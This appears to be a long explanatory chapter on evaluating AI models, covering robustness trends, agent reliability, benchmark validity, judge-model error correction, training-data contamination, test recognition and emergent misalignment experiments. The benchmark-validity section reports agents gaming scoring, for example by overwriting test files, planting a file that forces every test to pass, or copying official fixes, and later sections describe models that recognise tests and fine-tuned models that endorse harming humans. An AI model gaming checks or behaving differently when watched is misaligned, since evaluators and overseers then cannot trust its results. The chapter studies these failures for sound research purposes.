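A model's performance can also vary within the hospital where it was trained. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 detection model on two collections of X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first and 0.67 on the second. The second collection began less than a month after the first but continued for nearly 11 months after the first ended. Because the periods overlapped so much, the passage of time may not fully explain the difference.

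### Accuracy on the line

The straight line in the Berkeley results turned out to be common. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on changed data. On ImageNet and its remake, the fit had an R² of 0.996, where 1 would mean that every point lay on the line. For satellite images it was 0.984. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line but kept it on the line. Even methods much older than deep learning followed the same trend.

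The fit is best when both accuracies go through Φ⁻¹, the bell-curve conversion used in randomized smoothing. Recht and colleagues offer a simple account of how this could happen. Give each picture a difficulty t and each model a skill s, and suppose the model is right with probability Φ(s − t). If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation d, the model's average accuracy is

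Φ((s − m) / √(d² + 1)).

Applying Φ⁻¹ gives (s − m) / √(d² + 1), which increases linearly with skill, s. This holds on both test sets, so a model's converted score on one is a linear function of its converted score on the other. A harder test set has a larger m, which lowers every score without changing the ranking. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't claim it is the true cause.

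Researchers can use the line to judge methods meant to make models robust. A model may do better on new data just because it is better overall, so they measure how far its score is above the line, which Taori and colleagues call effective robustness. If a model scores 76.8% on the original ImageNet test, the 2019 line predicts 1.11 × 76.8 − 20.2, or about 65%, on the remake. If the model scores 68% there, its effective robustness is about three points. Another model might score 70% on the remake, but if the line predicts 71% for it, its effective robustness is minus one point.

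Researchers still use these tests. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses both the remake and ImageNet-C to study CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports enough numbers to compare two versions of CLIP with the old line.

| Version of CLIP | Original test | Remake | Predicted by the 2019 line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
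| As released | 68.4% | 61.9% | 55.7% | +6.2 points |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 81.3% | 70.6% | 70.0% | +0.6 points |

Fine-tuning made CLIP more accurate on both tests but removed nearly all of its advantage over the line for the 2019 models. That comparison is rough, because those models had trained on ImageNet and the released CLIP had not been fitted to it. Fine-tuning also lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches of the same objects from 48.3% to 45.1%. A group that looked only at the remake would have missed both losses.

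Similar tests now exist for robots. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tests robot-control models under four kinds of visual change, including new backgrounds and lighting. Its method succeeded 69.1% of the time on average, 11.4 percentage points above the best competing method. To check whether the gain came only from more varied training images, the researchers trained a standard model on the same images, and it did worse under all four changes.

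The line has exceptions, and some matter in practice. On the tumour slides from WILDS, Miller and colleagues found models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals whose accuracy at a new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. A new hospital comparing these models by their scores on familiar data would have almost no idea which would work on its own slides. The pattern also broke down for some kinds of artificial image damage, especially random noise on CIFAR-10. On wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from the rest.

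The relationship can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can make models that are more accurate on familiar data less accurate on changed data. A group should test at least a few models on labelled data from the new setting before relying on this relationship.

When labels are scarce, researchers can also measure how often pairs of models give the same answer. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that agreement on new data, like accuracy, is often linearly related to its value on the original data, and used this to predict accuracy on new data without labels for it.

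### Reworded requests and broken tools

Since researchers seldom know which questions a chatbot's training data included, they often change the conditions of a task and see whether the result changes. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a review of models that handle both images and text, notes that benchmarks rarely vary the wording of prompts systematically. A good score may therefore depend on a wording that happens to suit the model.

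At Princeton, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The group also tried five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. For each kind of change, the robustness score is

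accuracy with the change / ordinary accuracy,

with a maximum of 1. An agent that normally completes 80% of its tasks and completes 60% after rewording scores 0.75. One drawback is that gains and losses can cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail five tasks it used to complete and complete five it used to fail, it still scores 1. Comparing results task by task would reveal the difference.

Most models handled failed tools and changed formats well, but many had trouble with reworded instructions, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". Perhaps a broken tool is easier to handle because it usually returns an error message, while an agent that misreads a request gets no warning. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tested only some of the tool changes an agent would meet in use.

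Repeated runs often gave different results, even though the group had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on the general tasks their confidence was little better at separating successes from failures.

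Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose much faster. The evidence for a gap is good, but the size of the gap is uncertain. A single airline task counts for nearly four percentage points, and the overall reliability score depends on how they combined their measures. They also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, and another might have given different results.

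### Several successes in a row

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time sounds dependable. If its tries are independent, the chance that it succeeds five times in a row is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59,

or 59%. But tries at the same task usually aren't independent. If an agent's failures all fall on the same tenth of its tasks, the other 90% will pass all five tries.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on a small coding agent that tried 128 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 19.5% of its runs. If every run had independently had that chance of success, the agent would have failed about 23 tasks all eight times and almost certainly solved none all eight times. Instead, it failed 83 every time and solved 10 every time. Most of its failures were therefore predictable from an earlier run on the same task.

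In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models could repeatedly answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

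A model that gets 97% of answers right will get four independent answers all right only 89% of the time, so a lower score for consistency doesn't by itself show that the model is sensitive to small changes. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

To make the exam, Kelly and colleagues started with questions that at least one of five models had missed at least once in four tries. This deliberately left out the easiest material, so the exam doesn't measure how often chatbots get everyday questions wrong. Google says in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that frontier models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. That is compatible with the slow progress at Princeton, because the exam needs one answer at a time and an agent's task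 may take many steps. If each of 20 steps has an independent 99% chance of success, the whole task succeeds only 82% of the time.

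## Building a safety benchmark and checking what it measures

A few hundred prompts and some API credit are enough to make a benchmark, but it is harder to make one that measures what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim. Psychologists developed the idea for properties that can't be observed directly, such as personality, and a chatbot's safety is also such a property.

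In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. The 29 expert readers, led from Oxford, found a weakness in almost every benchmark. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are less certain than they look.

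### Defining the property and choosing the tasks

Suppose a group wants to know whether chatbots give dangerous advice about medicines. It could call a reply dangerous if a person who followed it would exceed the maximum dose on the drug's label, or take two drugs together against the label's instructions. This definition leaves out replies that are merely useless, and the group should state that in its paper.

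Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers they reviewed defined the property they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Many properties also had several parts, which Bean and colleagues recommend measuring separately. For example, a chatbot might give the correct maximum dose for every drug but fail to flag dangerous combinations, and a single score would hide that.

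The tasks are a sample from all the questions the group might have asked. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on convenience sampling, the use of whatever data were to hand. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers. For medicines, the convenient source would be pharmacy exams, but patients misspell drug names and forget to mention what else they take. A better method is to list the kinds of question patients ask, by drug, risk and language, and draw real examples at random from each kind.

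The group should also check which datasets already exist. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Papers announcing new models used only a small fraction of these datasets, and there was no common practice for choosing them. The review also found a trend towards fully synthetic data and a lack of naturalistic and non-English datasets. A few hundred real questions in Bengali might therefore add much more than another thousand English prompts written by a chatbot.

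### Scoring the answers

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but a model that picks the right maximum dose from four options may still give a worried parent bad advice. To test the advice, the group needs to collect free-form replies and have someone grade them. Grading by pharmacists is slow and expensive, so many groups use a judge model instead.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 replies are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it produces these counts:

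| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless replies | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| All replies | 92.5 | 907.5 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 9.25% of replies as harmful, nearly twice the true rate of 5%. It rarely flags a harmless reply, but there are 19 harmless replies for every harmful one, so 51% of its flags are false. The errors also shrink the differences between models. A model with a true rate of 1% would have 5.85% of its replies flagged, so a fivefold difference in true rates would look like less than a twofold one.

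Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula from 1978 that researchers devised for imperfect tests. Call the share of harmful replies that the judge catches its sensitivity, and the share of harmless replies that it passes its specificity. Then

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

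In the example, this gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85, or 5%. The formula recovers the overall rate but doesn't show which flags are false.

To use the formula, the group needs the judge's error rates, which it can estimate by having pharmacists label a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge wrongly flags five of 100 harmless replies, another hundred could easily have produced three or seven. The corrected figure would be 7.2% if the false-flag rate were 3%, but only 2.7% if it were 7%. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. By their formula, the pharmacists should spend most of their time on harmless replies, because uncertainty about false flags affects the result far more than uncertainty about missed harmful replies.

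The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on the labelled sample as on the rest. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one labelled sample for several models without a justification. Judges' accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Medicine is also regulated, so the group has reason to expect its judge to be less accurate on medical advice.

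Attacks make replies even harder to judge. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, attacked four open-weight chatbots and collected 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. One judge was right on as few as 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests and as many as 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Having the judges vote didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

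The title overstates the result somewhat. The researchers labelled only replies that a judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would score correctly. But the flagged replies determine an attack's reported success rate. An attack that tries the same request many times has many chances to trigger a false flag. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless replies 99.4% of the time. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false flags.

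Human labels need checking too. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts struggle to tell whether a chatbot's instructions for a bomb would work. The Munich and Montreal group avoided this problem by labelling whether a model complied with a harmful request, regardless of whether its instructions were correct. This standard is reasonable for testing refusals but poor for estimating how much damage a reply could do.

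### Running baselines

A baseline is a simple system whose score helps researchers interpret the scores of other systems. If a program that answers every question with "ask your pharmacist" gets a high safety score, that score doesn't account for usefulness.

τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, shows what can happen without such a check. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged booking database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that this do-nothing agent beats one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which succeeded on 35%.

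Zhu and colleagues, mostly at universities, audited ten popular agent benchmarks for two kinds of fault. A benchmark lacks task validity if an agent can succeed without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. It lacks outcome validity if the scoring program accepts bad work or rejects good work. Seven of the ten lacked task validity, and seven lacked outcome validity.

| Benchmark | Fault | Size of the error |
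|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | The agent can overwrite the files that test its work | An agent can score 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench (code for GPUs) | Tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Scoring accepts padded answers and some empty ones | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Real websites changed and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

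These errors can make a model look more dangerous as well as more capable. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. One of its attacks makes a database pause by sending it the command SLEEP, and the scoring program checked only whether that word appeared in the database's log. Agents passed by putting the word anywhere in a query, which raised their scores by 32.5 percentage points.

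In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues at Berkeley automated the search for flaws in benchmarks. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study a benchmark and write a program that gets the highest possible score without solving any of the tasks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks and reported 219 distinct flaws. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, an agent has to fix real software bugs, and the benchmark then runs tests in the same workspace where the agent's code is installed. BenchJack added a nine-line file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every result to a pass.

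Repairs stopped nearly all the original tricks, but BenchJack often found new ones. Repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four of the benchmarks. On those four, up to three rounds of repair brought the share below 10%, and on two of them it fell to zero. The rest had deeper problems, such as running the agent and the scoring program together, which their makers could fix only by redesigning the benchmark.

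To find out whether the models on an exploitable benchmark's leaderboard cheated, someone has to read what they did. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI examined 3,810 recorded passes in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. On 49 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark, they found that Claude Opus 4.7 deliberately exploited the benchmark on 24% and Claude Fable 5 on 73%. A common method was to look up the official fix in the project's version history. The rate then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra.

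A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it instead, and a study that examines only passes then leaves that task out. To check for this, Luo and colleagues looked at Fable 5 on only the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. Fable 5's cheating rate there was still 67%, so the dropped tasks don't explain the improvement. The comparison is rough, though, because the models ran under different settings, including different access to the internet. Fable 5's raw score greatly overstates how often it fixed bugs without cheating.

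### Safety scores that follow capability

A benchmark can have sound tasks and accurate scoring and still measure the wrong property. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks mainly measure a model's general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, a weighted sum of its scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They chose the weights to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the resulting scores captured 71% of it.

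They then compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and opposite rankings give −1. For comparison, American students' scores on the SAT and ACT mathematics exams have a correlation of about 0.8.

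| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
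| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour in every row, so the last row shows that more capable models were more sycophantic. The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a general-knowledge test, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had one of only 0.20. The Brier score also depends on how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones, so a more accurate model tends to do better on it even if it is no better calibrated.

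Ren and colleagues conclude that a developer could train a larger model, score higher on benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, and present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They want researchers to report how strongly new safety benchmarks correlate with capability, and to concentrate safety research on properties that don't improve automatically as models get better.

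A property can matter for safety even if it correlates with general capability. Better models probably know more about drug interactions and so give less dangerous advice. Patients benefit from that improvement regardless of its cause, and a hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know the score. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents. Their argument is much stronger as advice about which research deserves credit for safety than as a reason to stop measuring properties that correlate with capability.

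Even with a correlation of 0.8, some models can also be much less safe than their capability predicts, and users need to know about them. Researchers could look for such models by measuring each one's distance from the trend, as they do with effective robustness in image classifiers. The trend itself may change, since it comes from chat models available in 2024. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out; random scores would have a correlation near zero.

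Another check is whether benchmarks with the same label rank models similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Rankings on safety benchmarks with the same label were often only weakly correlated. BBQ's accuracy score, which is supposed to measure bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. This score is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, so those releases may contain almost no evidence about bias.

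Two benchmarks may agree only weakly because they measure different things under one name, as SycEval and ELEPHANT do with sycophancy, or because one of them is faulty. Correlations can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have to compare the definitions and read the questions.

### Test questions in the training data

Benchmarks become less reliable over time because their questions get into training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people copy a new benchmark into code repositories, forums and other datasets, where developers collect it along with other web data. Even benchmarks with restricted access can leak through these copies.

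*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* presents unusually direct evidence from November 2026 that benchmark questions leak into training data. Researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR tested four base models, which have finished the first stage of training but have not yet been trained as chat assistants. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, often in their original order and with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with the official solutions, and copied a typing error, "examble".

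The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. This adjustment is too harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's real ability on these tests probably lies between the two figures. A model that reproduces none of the questions may still have seen them.

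Recitation isn't always proof of a leak either. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word. All four models reproduced between 12% and 15% of it, probably because a model given one sentence of a pair can produce the other.

Later training can also expose a model to a benchmark's tests. The same researchers gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, tasks from an agent benchmark with hidden scoring rules. One task was to write a harmony in the style of Bach, with no stated limits on how high or low each voice could go. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included the exact range for all four voices, which appeared only in the hidden tests. During normal work, the model stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. These counts rely on a judge model, but the musical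 example is hard to explain unless training had exposed the model to the tests.

These were mostly tests of capability, but safety tests face the same risk. A model trained to refuse a published list of harmful requests will do well on that list even if it answers similar requests worded differently. A group can test for this by writing new versions of its questions. When the researchers used altered versions of 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. As with any new test set, some of that drop may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder.

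Leaks are easier to plan for before release. The group testing advice about medicines could publish half its questions and keep the other half private, then compare a model's scores on the two halves every few months. If the group assigned questions at random, a growing gap between the scores would suggest a leak. The private half won't stay entirely private, because testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer.

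### Models that recognise a test

A model may be able to tell that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions, because benchmark prompts tend to be tidier than real requests and often involve invented people and companies. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures this ability in frontier models, explains that recognizing a test can raise or lower a model's safety score. A model might behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it can tell that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

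*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs that six models recognize when they are being tested. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. For every model, the best probe had an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. This doesn't prove that the models use the information, and the probes may have picked up a difference in writing style unrelated to testing.

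*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models treated the conversation as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning, in every condition. This low rate is reassuring only if models write down what affects their answers.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. One outside evaluator nevertheless declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to know it was being tested.

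Researchers with a model's weights can try to remove the effect of test recognition on its behaviour. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in tests as it did with real users. They knew the adjustment had worked because they had created that difference themselves. Researchers can't make such adjustments to a closed model, but they can replace invented prompts with real requests and check whether the score changes. Röttger and colleagues found few datasets of real requests.

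## Reproducing a failure in a smaller model and finding its cause

A benchmark can show how often a model fails but seldom why. To find a cause, researchers have to vary one part of a model's training at a time. No university can afford to do this with a frontier model, so groups deliberately produce the failure in a model they can train or fine-tune themselves. Some call such a model a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists breed to study disease.

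### The coin at the end of the level

In an influential early example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and training makes the ones that lead to a reward more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers, at Cambridge, Tübingen, Edinburgh and DeepMind, published the work at a conference in 2022.

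In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the program still dodged enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. If the program had fallen into a pit, that would have been a failure of capability instead.

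The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, and going right was probably easier to learn. To test this explanation, the group put the coin in a random place in some training levels. Changing just 2% of levels made the program go for the coin far more often, and changing more levels helped further.

The result needs a baseline, because a program running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard program got the coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more than the 56% for a baseline program.

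How much variation a program needs depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for a program to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a program to find cheese in the corner of a maze, it kept relying on the cheese's usual location until they spread the cheese over quite a large area. The 2% figure therefore describes CoinRun and is not a reliable guide to other systems.

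The learned goal was hard to identify, even in such a simple game. The program might have learned to move right or to reach the wall beside the coin. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the program ran through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. Yet the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. This part and the part that chooses actions had learned different goals, neither of which was to reach the coin.

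### Bad code and bad advice

Language models learn from far more varied data than game-playing programs do, so it is harder to predict what else a language model will learn from a given set of examples. The most studied case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The group that discovered it announced it in February 2025 and published a fuller account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), in *Nature* the following January.

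The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw, without comment or warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what it would suggest to someone who was bored or fed up with their husband. In some answers, it said that AI should enslave humans, recommended hiring a hitman, or suggested taking expired medicines.

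The group collected many answers to each question and used GPT-4o to score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. The researchers dropped answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. By this measure, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did.

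A change in a model's behavior after fine-tuning doesn't show which feature of the data caused it. The researchers therefore trained other models on datasets that differed from the first in a known way.

| Fine-tuning data | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | | Misaligned answers on unrelated subjects |
| Secure code for similar requests | Any training on code does it | No similar effect |
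| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example to teach a class | The flawed code itself does it | No similar effect |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Losing the habit of refusing does it | The model complies with harmful requests but isn't broadly misaligned |

The third row is the most informative, because the model learned to write the same code in both cases and only the user's request differed. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, since secretly adding a flaw to someone's program is malicious and supplying one on request isn't. The last row distinguishes the effect from a jailbreak, because models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests.

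The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o, and close to zero for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, it stayed below 10% on the original questions. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate in every model, even those that had seemed unaffected. Models trained on number sequences written by an "evil" chatbot also gave the most misaligned answers when the questions looked like the training data.

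The authors' affiliations are typical of this subject: Truthful AI (a research organisation in Berkeley), the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, Britain's AI Security Institute, the Warsaw University of Technology, University College London, the University of Toronto, Stanford, and the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI supplied credits through its Researcher Access Program. The group could choose the data for fine-tuning OpenAI's models but couldn't look inside them, so it used Qwen to follow how the behaviour developed during training.

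*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict the result.

### Smaller models

Later in 2025, Turner and colleagues used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports to produce the effect in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and a 14-billion-weight model reached that rate while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

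Researchers have shown that a very small change to a model can cause emergent misalignment. In a common training method called LoRA, the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts a small add-on to some of them. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers, but the smallest add-on, of rank 1, is the product of one column and one row and has only 8,192 numbers to adjust. A single rank-1 add-on was enough to cause the misalignment, so researchers have much less to search through when they look for the cause.

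In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn repeated the experiment in four open models with medical, legal and security advice. For each subject, they trained one copy on 5,400 subtly harmful answers and another on good ones.

| Model | Bad medical advice | Bad legal advice | Bad security advice | Highest rate after good advice |
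|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 0.0% |

The contrast between bad and good advice is too large and consistent to be due to chance. The differences between models are much less certain. Each figure comes from one training run and 30 answers to each of the eight questions, so unusual answers to one question could move a rate by several percentage points.

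### How much of the rate is measurement

In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, a position paper from ETH Zurich, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored one set of answers with different judges and slightly different rules, such as whether a score exactly on the threshold counts. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also object to the wording of the usual instructions to the judge, which begin with a worry that the model might be harmful to humans.

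The same group fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd data. Following earlier experiments by Woodruff and Bostock, they used unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for badly played recorders, and answers about excrement. They counted 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent answers as misaligned, respectively. Researchers who find a rate of 5% after training on malicious data therefore can't attribute it to the malice. The rates of 20% to 50% in the OpenAI models are far above this baseline, though the baseline comes from a different model.

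Experiments on remedies need controls too. OpenAI researchers reported that fewer than 200 examples of secure code were enough to undo the misalignment in GPT-4o. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reported a similar recovery in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. About 40 examples of good advice restored the model, and it then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. This result covers one model and mainly one subject, so it doesn't overturn the GPT-4o finding, but anyone repeating the GPT-4o experiment should check for differences in answer length.

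A single rate can also hide what kind of harm a model does. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, another group at ETH Zurich, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and tested all 104 resulting models for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice hasn't generalised if it only gives more bad medical advice.

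Their score measures how far a model has moved towards the worst possible rate:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If deception rises from 60% to 80%, the score is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. A rise from zero to 20% scores only 0.2. Results on the original eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average change over all the behaviours, but were a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

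### Reading and changing a model's activity

Comparing datasets can show what kind of training causes a failure. To learn how the failure works inside the model, researchers examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers.

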